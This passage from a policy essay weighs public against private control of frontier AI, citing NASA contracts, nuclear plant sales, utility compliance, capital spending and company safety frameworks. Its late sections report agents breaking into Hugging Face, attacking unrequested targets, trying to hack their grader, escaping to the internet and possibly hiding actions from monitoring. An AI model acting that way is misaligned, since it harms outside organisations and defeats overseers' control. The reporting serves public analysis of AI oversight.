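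SpaceX also had a great deal of government help. Between 2006 and 2011 NASA paid $396 million towards developing the Falcon 9 and the Dragon cargo capsule, almost half the cost, while the company invested $454 million, according to Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*. In 2008, before the Falcon 9 had flown, NASA also awarded SpaceX a contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. This was a government programme that hired a company on new terms, and without it SpaceX might not have built the rocket when it did.

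Zapata, an analyst at NASA, also compares the new cargo flights with the space shuttle, using NASA's actual spending. NASA paid one of its two commercial suppliers about $89,000 per kilogram delivered to the station and the other about $135,000, compared with about $272,000 on the shuttle. These figures include payments for flights that delivered nothing. But private contractors built the shuttle too, and it had to carry astronauts as well as cargo, so the difference is due more to the contract and the design than to private ownership.

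Fixed-price contracts can also fail. NASA spent $39 million on another company, Rocketplane Kistler, which did not get past the early stages. Boeing agreed to develop its Starliner capsule at a fixed price, but thrusters failed on the first crewed flight, and the two pilots had to come home in a SpaceX capsule. According to The Space Review, Boeing lost $2 billion by exceeding its fixed prices and was reportedly considering leaving the commercial space market. Cheaper rockets have not necessarily lowered NASA's bills either. Its payments to launch providers have risen by 4% a year, according to Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025), and government customers often pay more than the advertised price because they need extra safety and integration work.

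The most useful lesson for AI is that a government can get much of a company's efficiency while keeping its say over the goal. The savings on oversight are harder to repeat in AI. A cargo rocket that fails usually destroys only its cargo, so NASA could supervise it less closely. A model that might harm millions of people would need closer supervision, which would reduce the savings.

### Nuclear plants before and after sale

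In Hart and colleagues' model, private owners cut costs in ways that damage quality when a contract cannot specify the quality required. Nuclear safety seems a good example, since no contract can describe every precaution that a careful operator takes. About half of American nuclear plants changed owners within a few years, which allows a useful comparison with the rest.

Until the late 1990s, local electricity monopolies owned US nuclear reactors, and regulators set the monopolies' prices to cover costs and a reasonable return. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and the monopolies sold almost half of the 103 reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Most of the sellers already belonged to private investors, although some of the research calls them "public utilities", a term that refers to the service they provided. New York's state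 power authority, which sold two reactors in 2000, was an exception. The sales are therefore mainly evidence about the effects of stronger profit incentives, and only weak evidence about the effects of replacing a government owner with a private one.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that were up for sale with the change at other reactors over the same period, so that an industry-wide improvement would not count as an effect of the sales. She also adjusted for the reactors' size and technology. After the sales, the sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Such events are rare, so her estimates are imprecise, but they give no sign that safety got worse.

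The new owners also produced more electricity. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that the reactors' operating performance rose by 10%, mostly because outages were shorter. Shorter outages could have made the reactors less safe if the owners had hurried repairs or kept faulty reactors running.

Hausman argues that safety and profit went together. Customers paid most of the cost of an idle reactor under the old system, but shareholders paid it after the sales. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, puts the profit from one more hour of operation at a typical plant at about $120,000, so a ten-day shutdown would cost the owner nearly $29 million. An owner who skimped on maintenance could easily lose more than he saved. The Hart model assumes that the contractor doesn't pay for the damage his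 cost cuts do, but here the plant owner paid for a good part of it.

The evidence that safety improved is weaker than the evidence that it did not decline. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated Hausman's analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered mistakes in the data and methods. The effect of the sales became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Their criticism concerns only one of Hausman's safety measures, though a primary one, and she published a reply.

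The effects of the different changes are also hard to separate. The reactors got new owners and lost their guaranteed prices at about the same time, and many joined large fleets, leaving three companies in control of a third of the country's nuclear capacity. Experience elsewhere suggests that better management doesn't always require private owners. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) cites research on Indian states that handed their coal plants to independent but still state-owned companies, after which forced outages at the plants fell by 25%. A government AI project with its own budget and managers might likewise perform better than one inside a ministry.

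### Public utilities that break the law

Power plants, hospitals and water utilities allow a more direct comparison between public and private owners, because many owners of both kinds must obey the same environmental laws. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) found that public owners broke these laws more often than private owners did, the opposite of what one would expect if private owners were more willing to sacrifice quality.

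They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and almost 90% of the water utilities. The comparison adjusts for differences between states and between years, and for features such as facility size, past violations, and local poverty and unemployment. The table shows the estimated effect of public ownership on an otherwise typical facility.

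| Violation | Average for all facilities | Difference if publicly owned | Difference relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the air law during the year | 11% of facilities | About 1 percentage point more | 9% more |
| Serious breach of the air law during the year | 5% of facilities | About 1 percentage point more | 20% more |
| Breach of drinking-water health standards | 0.15 per utility per year | 0.02 more | 14% more |
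| Failure to test or report on drinking water | 0.69 per utility per year | 0.18 more | 29% more |

The differences are consistent but small in absolute terms. A public water utility would have one more health violation every fifty years than a similar private one, and one more testing or reporting violation every five or six years. Testing and reporting violations probably depend more on management, because health violations can result from a polluted river the utility didn't choose.

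Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital than a private one for breaking the air law. They may have been slightly less likely to take formal action against public water utilities, but that difference could be due to chance. There was almost no difference between public and private facilities across the full range of punishments under the air law.

Konisky and Teodoro offer a political explanation. A private utility can usually recover the cost of obeying the law through its prices, while a public one may have to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. Fines are also a weaker threat to a public body, since the public ends up paying them, and a regulator can't credibly threaten to close a city's only water supply. Public bodies have powerful political allies too. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, fought environmental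 laws that blocked its Tellico Dam, lost in court, and then got an exemption from Congress.

The main confounder is that public facilities may have harder jobs, since they often serve people whom private firms don't want as customers. County-level poverty figures capture this only roughly. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large facility under the air law, the gap between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant. Konisky also warned against treating the study as a simple argument for privatisation, which can bring problems such as a loss of accountability. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that he also suggested giving public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

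Even so, the study exposes a weakness in the case for a government-led AI project, which relies on officials being more careful than shareholders. Careful officials would still need someone to check them. The president might treat such a project as vital to national security, and a safety regulator would then have even less chance against it than environmental officials had against a dam. Decades of government work on nuclear weapons also left contamination that officials are still cleaning up, including at Hanford.

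### Accidents that nobody can insure

The results from nuclear power depend heavily on a strong regulator. After a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected plants more often and demanded more detailed reports, as David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell describe. In the late 1980s, its closer monitoring led to shutdowns of several years at plants it considered unsafe. The industry also set up its own body to detect poor operators. By the time of the sales, a buyer knew that poor safety could cost years of revenue. In a summary of her research, Hausman (2014) writes that her explanation relies on this threat and that the result might not hold under weaker rules.

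AI companies don't face the same threat, because no American regulator has clear authority to stop their work. Competition probably encourages them to fix faults that annoy customers. But their advantage depends much more than a reactor owner's on releasing the next model early, so every month of testing may help a rival. A reactor owner makes money by running a familiar machine for decades, and it can't win customers from competitors by skipping an inspection. The incentive that seems to have protected nuclear safety could therefore make AI less safe.

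The nuclear studies also cannot measure the most important risk, a catastrophic accident, because no American reactor had one in the years after the sales. Hausman therefore had to assume that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a large one. That is reasonable for reactors because engineers understand many of the ways a small failure can grow into a meltdown. Nobody knows nearly as much about how an AI model might escape human control. Better training could make a model both more reliable in everyday use and capable of much greater harm, in which case its record on small tasks would be misleading.

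There have been too few nuclear disasters to settle whether public or private owners are safer. The Soviet state ran the plant at Chernobyl, and a private company ran the one at Fukushima. In both countries, regulators were too close to the operators they were supposed to supervise, which suggests that a regulator's independence may matter more than who owns the plant.

A private nuclear operator doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American plants had to carry about $660 million in insurance in the 1980s (Dubin and Rothwell, *Preparing for the Improbable*, 1987). The law also limits what operators must pay beyond their insurance. The required sum has grown since, but Fukushima has cost Japan well over $100 billion. Hausman considers this limited liability one reason an operator's own incentives are not enough.

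An AI catastrophe would be even harder to insure, because insurers have no past examples to base premiums on. The public would bear most of that risk whether a company or the government owned the project, much as it did when the government took on DuPont's liabilities at Hanford. Making the owner pay for damage afterwards would therefore do little to prevent the worst accidents. A regulator would need the power to stop dangerous work in advance, and the record of public utilities suggests that it could stop a company more easily than another part of its own government.

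## The money, speed and worldwide reach of AI companies

The practical case for company control is that companies already have the money, machines and customers that a government project would have to find. Their lead is large, but much of it exists because governments have chosen to spend so little. Building a more capable model is also not always the fastest way to produce something useful to the public.

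### Capital

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta forecast combined capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of it pays for AI chips, servers and the data centres that house them. Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion. The total is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026).

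For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost roughly 0.3% of American GDP a year while it ran. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses the project's peak share, 0.4%, and equates it to $122 billion, which implies a GDP of about $30.5 trillion in mid-2025. GDP was growing at an annual rate of 6.2%, before subtracting inflation, in the third quarter of 2026 (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). If it has grown by about 7% since mid-2025, it is now $32.6 trillion, and 0.3% of that is $98 billion. Three years at that rate would cost about $290 billion.

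| Spending | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Four American companies' capital spending in 2026 | 720–740 |
| Manhattan Project at the same share of today's GDP, all three years | About 290 |
| Manhattan Project at the same share of today's GDP, average year | About 98 |
| European Union's planned fund for very large AI data centres, over several years | About 23 |
| Early funding for the US Genesis Mission, December 2025 | 0.32 |

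The four companies are therefore spending about two and a half times as much in one year as the whole Manhattan Project would cost at today's scale. The comparison exaggerates their effort on frontier AI, because the Manhattan Project had a single aim, while the companies' worldwide spending covers data centres that also run shops, video sites and office software. Amazon's figure also includes warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter. Amazon and Microsoft also build much of their capacity to rent to others, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

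The US government could afford a project the size of the Manhattan Project. It spends about $7 trillion a year, so $98 billion would be 1.4% of its budget. But the companies have already persuaded investors, while a president would still have to persuade Congress and keep its support. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it.

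Private money can also run out. Murugaboopathy (2026) reports in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* that the same four companies and Oracle made capital investments of $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their businesses generated $542.9 billion in cash. This was the first time in data going back to 2011 that their spending exceeded the cash they generated. In the third quarter, Amazon took on $48 billion of long-term debt, and Alphabet raised $29 billion from debt and $12 billion from selling shares.

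Investors are uneasy about AI companies' capital spending. In a November survey of fund managers by Bank of America, 52% expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending. Customers seem more confident. In PYMNTS's own survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies, none planned to cut their AI budgets. The AI companies expect to spend more in 2027. Their capital gives them an advantage for now, but it depends on investors staying patient.

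### Computing power

Companies have replaced governments and universities as the main owners of AI supercomputers, the large clusters of chips that train models. In the 500 systems covered by *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), companies' share of total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. In mid-2023 the leading system was still Frontier, a $600 million machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion.

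The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and a single new system could noticeably change the shares. The shift is probably real, though, and may be larger than it appears, because companies publish less about their machines than governments do. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. At those rates, the ratio between them doubles about every two years.

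Public bodies can also train models on rented private machines. A government would get enough computing power for a frontier project most quickly by pooling what companies already have. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that such a project in the United States could do a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027, about 500 times as many as in the largest run known when they made the estimate.

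Berg and Ho reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from the Apollo programme's peak share of GDP, 0.8%, which would be $244 billion a year. They assume that spending stays at that level for three years, that a fifth of it goes on things other than hardware, and that chips improve by 30% a year. The resulting machines could do about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days. The second method extrapolates the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to American customers and gives about 3 × 10²⁹. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, but they think gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it.

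A project on this scale would be about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling the companies' computing power without spending any more would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and put it about a year ahead. These estimates assume strong political support and don't account for the extra demand raising prices. Developers also need time for smaller test runs before a very large one, however many chips they have. No such project began in 2025, so the 2027 date is probably no longer achievable.

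The four companies that spend the most have since raised their investment to about three times the $244 billion a year of an Apollo-sized government project. A government that matched Apollo would therefore spend less than the industry already does, and most of its advantage would come from concentrating computing power on one model. The companies use much of that power to serve customers, many of whom would get slower service or none if the government took it for training.

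### Customers abroad and the limits on reaching them

OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people, about one in seven worldwide, use its products every week. Alphabet announced in October 2026 that its Gemini assistant had reached a billion users, according to the Israeli news site ynet. These are the companies' own counts and may not be comparable. Someone who asks one question can count as much as someone who uses a model all day. Even so, no public AI project has an audience close to this size.

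Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Europe and Asia as well as shareholders in the Gulf and Singapore. OpenAI is also a partner in a large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. But most of the machines are still in the United States, which hosted about 75% of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' data, compared with 15% in China. People in other countries can use American models over the internet, but the US government could cut them off more easily than if the machines were spread around the world.

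The US government already limits where the AI industry can sell. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and exporters need its permission to send the best chips to some other countries, including those in the Gulf. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, which has about 17% of the world's population. China also blocks many foreign online services, so the companies could not reach most people there even if American policy changed.

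Foreign regulators can also block or delay products. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. Meta postponed its AI assistant in the European Union until 2025 after a dispute about training models on people's posts. These delays reduced the companies' reach, but some people who had to wait may have valued the protection.

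A company with a billion users may let only some of them use its strongest models. The US government restricted Fable 5, and Google itself initially limited access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced in September 2026. Such limits can be sensible when a model could help someone attack computer systems. They also mean that the companies' less dangerous products reach the most people, while a small number of customers get the most capable ones first.

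Price is another barrier. The leading companies offer free versions with tighter limits on use, but their most expensive personal subscriptions cost around $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, which is more than the average income in the world's poorest countries. About a quarter of the world's people do not use the internet at all. Companies have little commercial reason to serve people who can't pay and aren't worth much to advertisers, while a public project could make serving them its purpose.

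### What public projects have delivered

Public AI projects are much smaller than the leading companies' efforts, and most of them rely on companies for something essential.

| Project | Who runs it | What it has built or plans | What it gets from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | US Department of Energy | A platform that links national laboratories' supercomputers and data, to speed up science with AI | Models, chips and expertise, through agreements with firms including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
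| Apertus | Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | A fully open language model, released in September 2025 | Nvidia chips |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | A family of models that anyone can download, the first in 2023 | Amazon's cloud, which it used to train its 180-billion-parameter model |
| K2 Think | A state-funded university in Abu Dhabi and the technology group G42 | A model for mathematics and other reasoning, released in September 2025 | An existing model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which it built on |
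| AI gigafactories | European Union and member states | Up to five data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each | Part of the money, and the chips |
| IndiaAI Mission | Indian government | Subsidised computing power for Indian developers | Private data centres, and startups such as Sarvam to train models |

Apertus is probably the best evidence of what a public team can do on a modest budget, because its developers published the training data and code as well as the model. They trained it on text in more than a thousand languages, including Romansh, a language few commercial developers would consider worth the effort. They also tried to leave out websites whose owners had objected. Anyone may study, change and use the model, whereas frontier companies do not publish their training data.

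Apertus was trained with far less computation than frontier models. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations needed for training as six times the product of these two numbers, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴. Berg and Ho estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵, more than three times as many. The largest training run they knew of in mid-2025 took over 60 times as many as Apertus. Apertus shows that a public team can build a useful open model, but because of this difference in scale, it doesn't show whether such a team could match a frontier company if it had the same resources.

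Europe's gigafactories would narrow the gap in equipment, though each would have only half as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025. Newer chips would make up some of the difference. The planned €20 billion fund (roughly $23 billion) equals about 3% of what the four American companies are investing in 2026. The data centres would also need a team that can train a frontier model in them.

The Genesis Mission has access to some of the world's largest public supercomputers, but President Trump launched it in November 2025 to accelerate research in fields such as energy and materials, not to build AGI. The leading AI companies are taking part, which suggests that the US government sees them as suppliers to its main civilian AI programme, not as competitors.

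State involvement is growing in other ways. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes governments supplying computing power, subsidies and investment, and sometimes asking for shares in return. India, for example, has reportedly considered taking a small stake in Sarvam. But these policies mostly strengthen companies, so they are weak evidence that a state could do the companies' work itself.

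Money might not be enough to close the gap between governments and AI companies. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood responds to a 2024 proposal for the US government to build its own AI, from chips to applications. He argues that the government can't simply buy the necessary expertise. He expects leading researchers to want competitive pay, a clear mission and colleagues who support high performers, and many to leave once companies offer them more. Lockwood works in the AI infrastructure business, so he isn't neutral, but the pay gap is real. The main federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, while Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025.

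A government could avoid its own pay scale by hiring contractors, as the United States already does at Oak Ridge and many other national laboratories. It would then have to pay roughly market rates, and the project would resemble the Manhattan Project more than a ministry. Some researchers might accept less money to serve the public, but nobody knows how many, because no government has seriously tried to recruit a full frontier team.

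*Build AI by the People, for the People*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, concedes that a public AI model might be worse and take longer to build, but argues that wider access would be worth it. The essay says that buying a model from a company would not be enough, because the public would not know in detail how the company had trained it and would have no control over the process. It also points out that a government wouldn't need to own chip factories or data centres.

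This argument works well for a project like Apertus, whose users mainly need a dependable model that nobody can take away. It is weaker for frontier AI. When the essay was written, a competitive training run cost about $100 million. A public developer could now spend several billion dollars on a machine and still be behind. A second-best model is also little help to a government that wants to decide how the most capable model is trained and used.

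### How profit affects speed and access

AI companies use revenue from their products to help pay for further development. Google's cloud revenue roughly doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that income helps the company build data centres and train its next models. These models cost a lot to develop but relatively little to offer to one more person, so companies have a reason to find as many customers as they can. OpenAI began testing advertisements in early 2026, which lets it earn money from people who don't subscribe. Advertising helps to fund free access, but it also gives the company a reason to hold people's attention for longer than is good for them.

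The need for revenue also makes it harder to delay a release. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors facing uncertain returns will tend to fund computing power in steps, seeing how well the resulting products sell before deciding whether to pay for the next increase. A developer that holds back a finished model for six months of testing therefore loses six months of revenue from it and may also delay funding for its next model. The pressure is greater when companies borrow to build, because lenders expect payment whether or not the model is ready.

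Investors can also slow development. If they refused to fund another round of data centres, companies would have to train fewer or smaller models. But investors would refuse because they expected poor returns, and a dangerous model can be very profitable.

Companies can build very fast. Berg and Ho write that xAI built Colossus in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be considered very impressive for a similar project. Part of that speed came from running gas turbines instead of waiting for enough power from the grid. xAI ran them without the usual air pollution permits, on the view that temporary turbines did not need them. The faster build did little for people living nearby in Memphis, who complained about the pollution.

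How quickly companies improve their models is a poor measure of how soon the public benefits. For example, a hospital still has to test a medical model and train its staff, however quickly the developer built it. Google DeepMind achieved both rapid progress and early public benefit with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The company trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a collection built up over decades of largely public research. In 2022, the company and a European public research institute offered scientists everywhere free predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

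Google DeepMind shared less of the next version, AlphaFold 3. When it announced the model in 2024, it let scientists use it through a website that limited the number and type of predictions, but it didn't release the code. Its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the model to develop drugs. Many scientists protested, and Google DeepMind released the code six months after the announcement, though only for non-commercial use. The company had built the better model quickly, but its commercial interests delayed some of the benefit to other researchers, much as Celera's licences had held back work on genes.

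Governments could reduce that delay without building models themselves. Kalash proposes that companies receiving public computing power, energy infrastructure, data or contracts should give something specific in return, such as cheap computing power for universities, access for researchers, or AI tools for schools and hospitals. A government would need to agree on these terms before giving its support, while the company still needed it. These terms could spread the benefits of private development more widely, but they would not give the public a say in how fast companies develop more capable models.

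## How AI companies have treated safety while competing

American companies develop their models at a pace set mostly by rules they write for themselves. As competition grew, OpenAI and Anthropic each loosened some of these rules. In 2026 they also stopped or delayed some of their most valuable work, usually after their models had misbehaved.

### Safety frameworks under pressure

The leading companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The promise was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which describes the policy as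 a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic (2026) wrote when it announced the new version that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for published risk reports and outside review of them, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

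Anthropic's duty to stop used to depend on how dangerous its models were, but under the new rule it also depends on how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety when the race is close, so the new rule allows Anthropic to continue when a pause might matter most. The company's best defence is that stopping alone might achieve little, as Gan's model also suggests. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic has since trained anything that the old rule would have forbidden.

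Anthropic has also begun to change its safety policy more often. It revised the policy three times in the 29 months before version 3.0, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July, about one a month. Each revision may have improved the policy, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can rewrite every month.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

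Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, which comes close to making a race to the bottom written policy, since it lets one company be less careful because another was careless. The third condition may be easy to meet. Once one dangerous system is on the market, a second adds less danger than the first did, so each developer could conclude that its own adjustment did little harm. The fourth condition limits the damage, because OpenAI would have to stay somewhat safer than the developer it was responding to. OpenAI also promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to see whether it ever makes one.

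Under the same revision, testing whether a model could spread disinformation became voluntary instead of mandatory, but the main requirements stayed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires sufficient safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development. The group that oversees the framework and recommends safeguards is made up of leaders at OpenAI, the company that wants to sell the model.

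The Decoder notes reports from the time that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. This is weaker evidence than the changes in the written rules, because OpenAI had automated some of its testing, and automated tests can be both quicker and more thorough. But a company afraid of losing its lead would also be expected to shorten its testing.

### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses of 2026

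In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own. A large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet. This is his own forecast and is hard to check.

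Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare the latest models for release. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's models had caused similar but less severe incidents. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its higher-risk training for several weeks.

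A second escape at OpenAI led to a broader pause. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the same weeks, OpenAI shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

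The table also includes a delay that Anthropic announced in November.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | What had happened | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training and outside hacking tests | Its models had caused less severe incidents | Several weeks for the training |
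| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | Less than two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had exceeded its limits in internal tests | A successor was out by late November |
| Anthropic, November | First stage of training its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

The pauses support the argument that companies can act faster than governments. OpenAI stopped its most important work within days of the September escape, though no law required it to. It also decided by itself when the work was safe to resume, and outsiders had reason to doubt its judgement. On 22 October two non-profits that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could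 have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its live systems, but the two groups had not verified this.

By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The risk to these organisations was an externality, since they had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Most of them probably learned of the risk only when the company wrote to them.

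### Calls to slow down together

Some employees of AI companies called for a general slowdown in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei links to it in his September essay, where he argues that companies must slow the rate at which their models become more capable so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models would give them plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

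His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would first let outside evaluators work inside it, with employee-like access, to check whether it follows its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second needs government help, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

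Sam Altman replied that he agreed pacing was needed and said it had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). That would protect people from misuse, but not from accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face attack. Neither man endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

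Mark Zuckerberg implied that AI companies had no need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support him, since those companies also stopped without an agreement. But the pauses were short, and a company that will stop alone for two weeks might not do so for a year. Anthropic had given up its promise of an open-ended pause because its rivals had made no such promise.

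Altman's reply is a small example of a race to the top, because one company's pledge led another to match it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic encourages this by asking new recruits who chose it for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some recruits praise a practice mainly to fit in. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and doing so pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be safer. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field but thinks the influence is worth it.

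Agreement in principle has not yet led to a common limit. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to pace its own technology, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic began to carry out its pledge on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly like those its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and some details of how the models are built. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.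 By then the White House accord had also committed other companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators.

The right to publish is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which affects how urgent a slowdown is. Without such reports, the public would have to rely on the company's own estimate.

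A month before METR's access to Anthropic began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority to check the company. METR itself discloses that some of its employees have close friends at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also houses some of those companies' staff. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Nolan (2026) called the access permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, but Gyges notes that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

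The publishing terms address part of this criticism, since METR can now publish findings that embarrass Anthropic without its permission, but METR still can't stop a training run. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors are backed by a government that can impose penalties. Mowshowitz adds that the companies haven't given evaluators full employee-like access because they want to protect their trade secrets. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has since announced at least some form of embedded evaluators.

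### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

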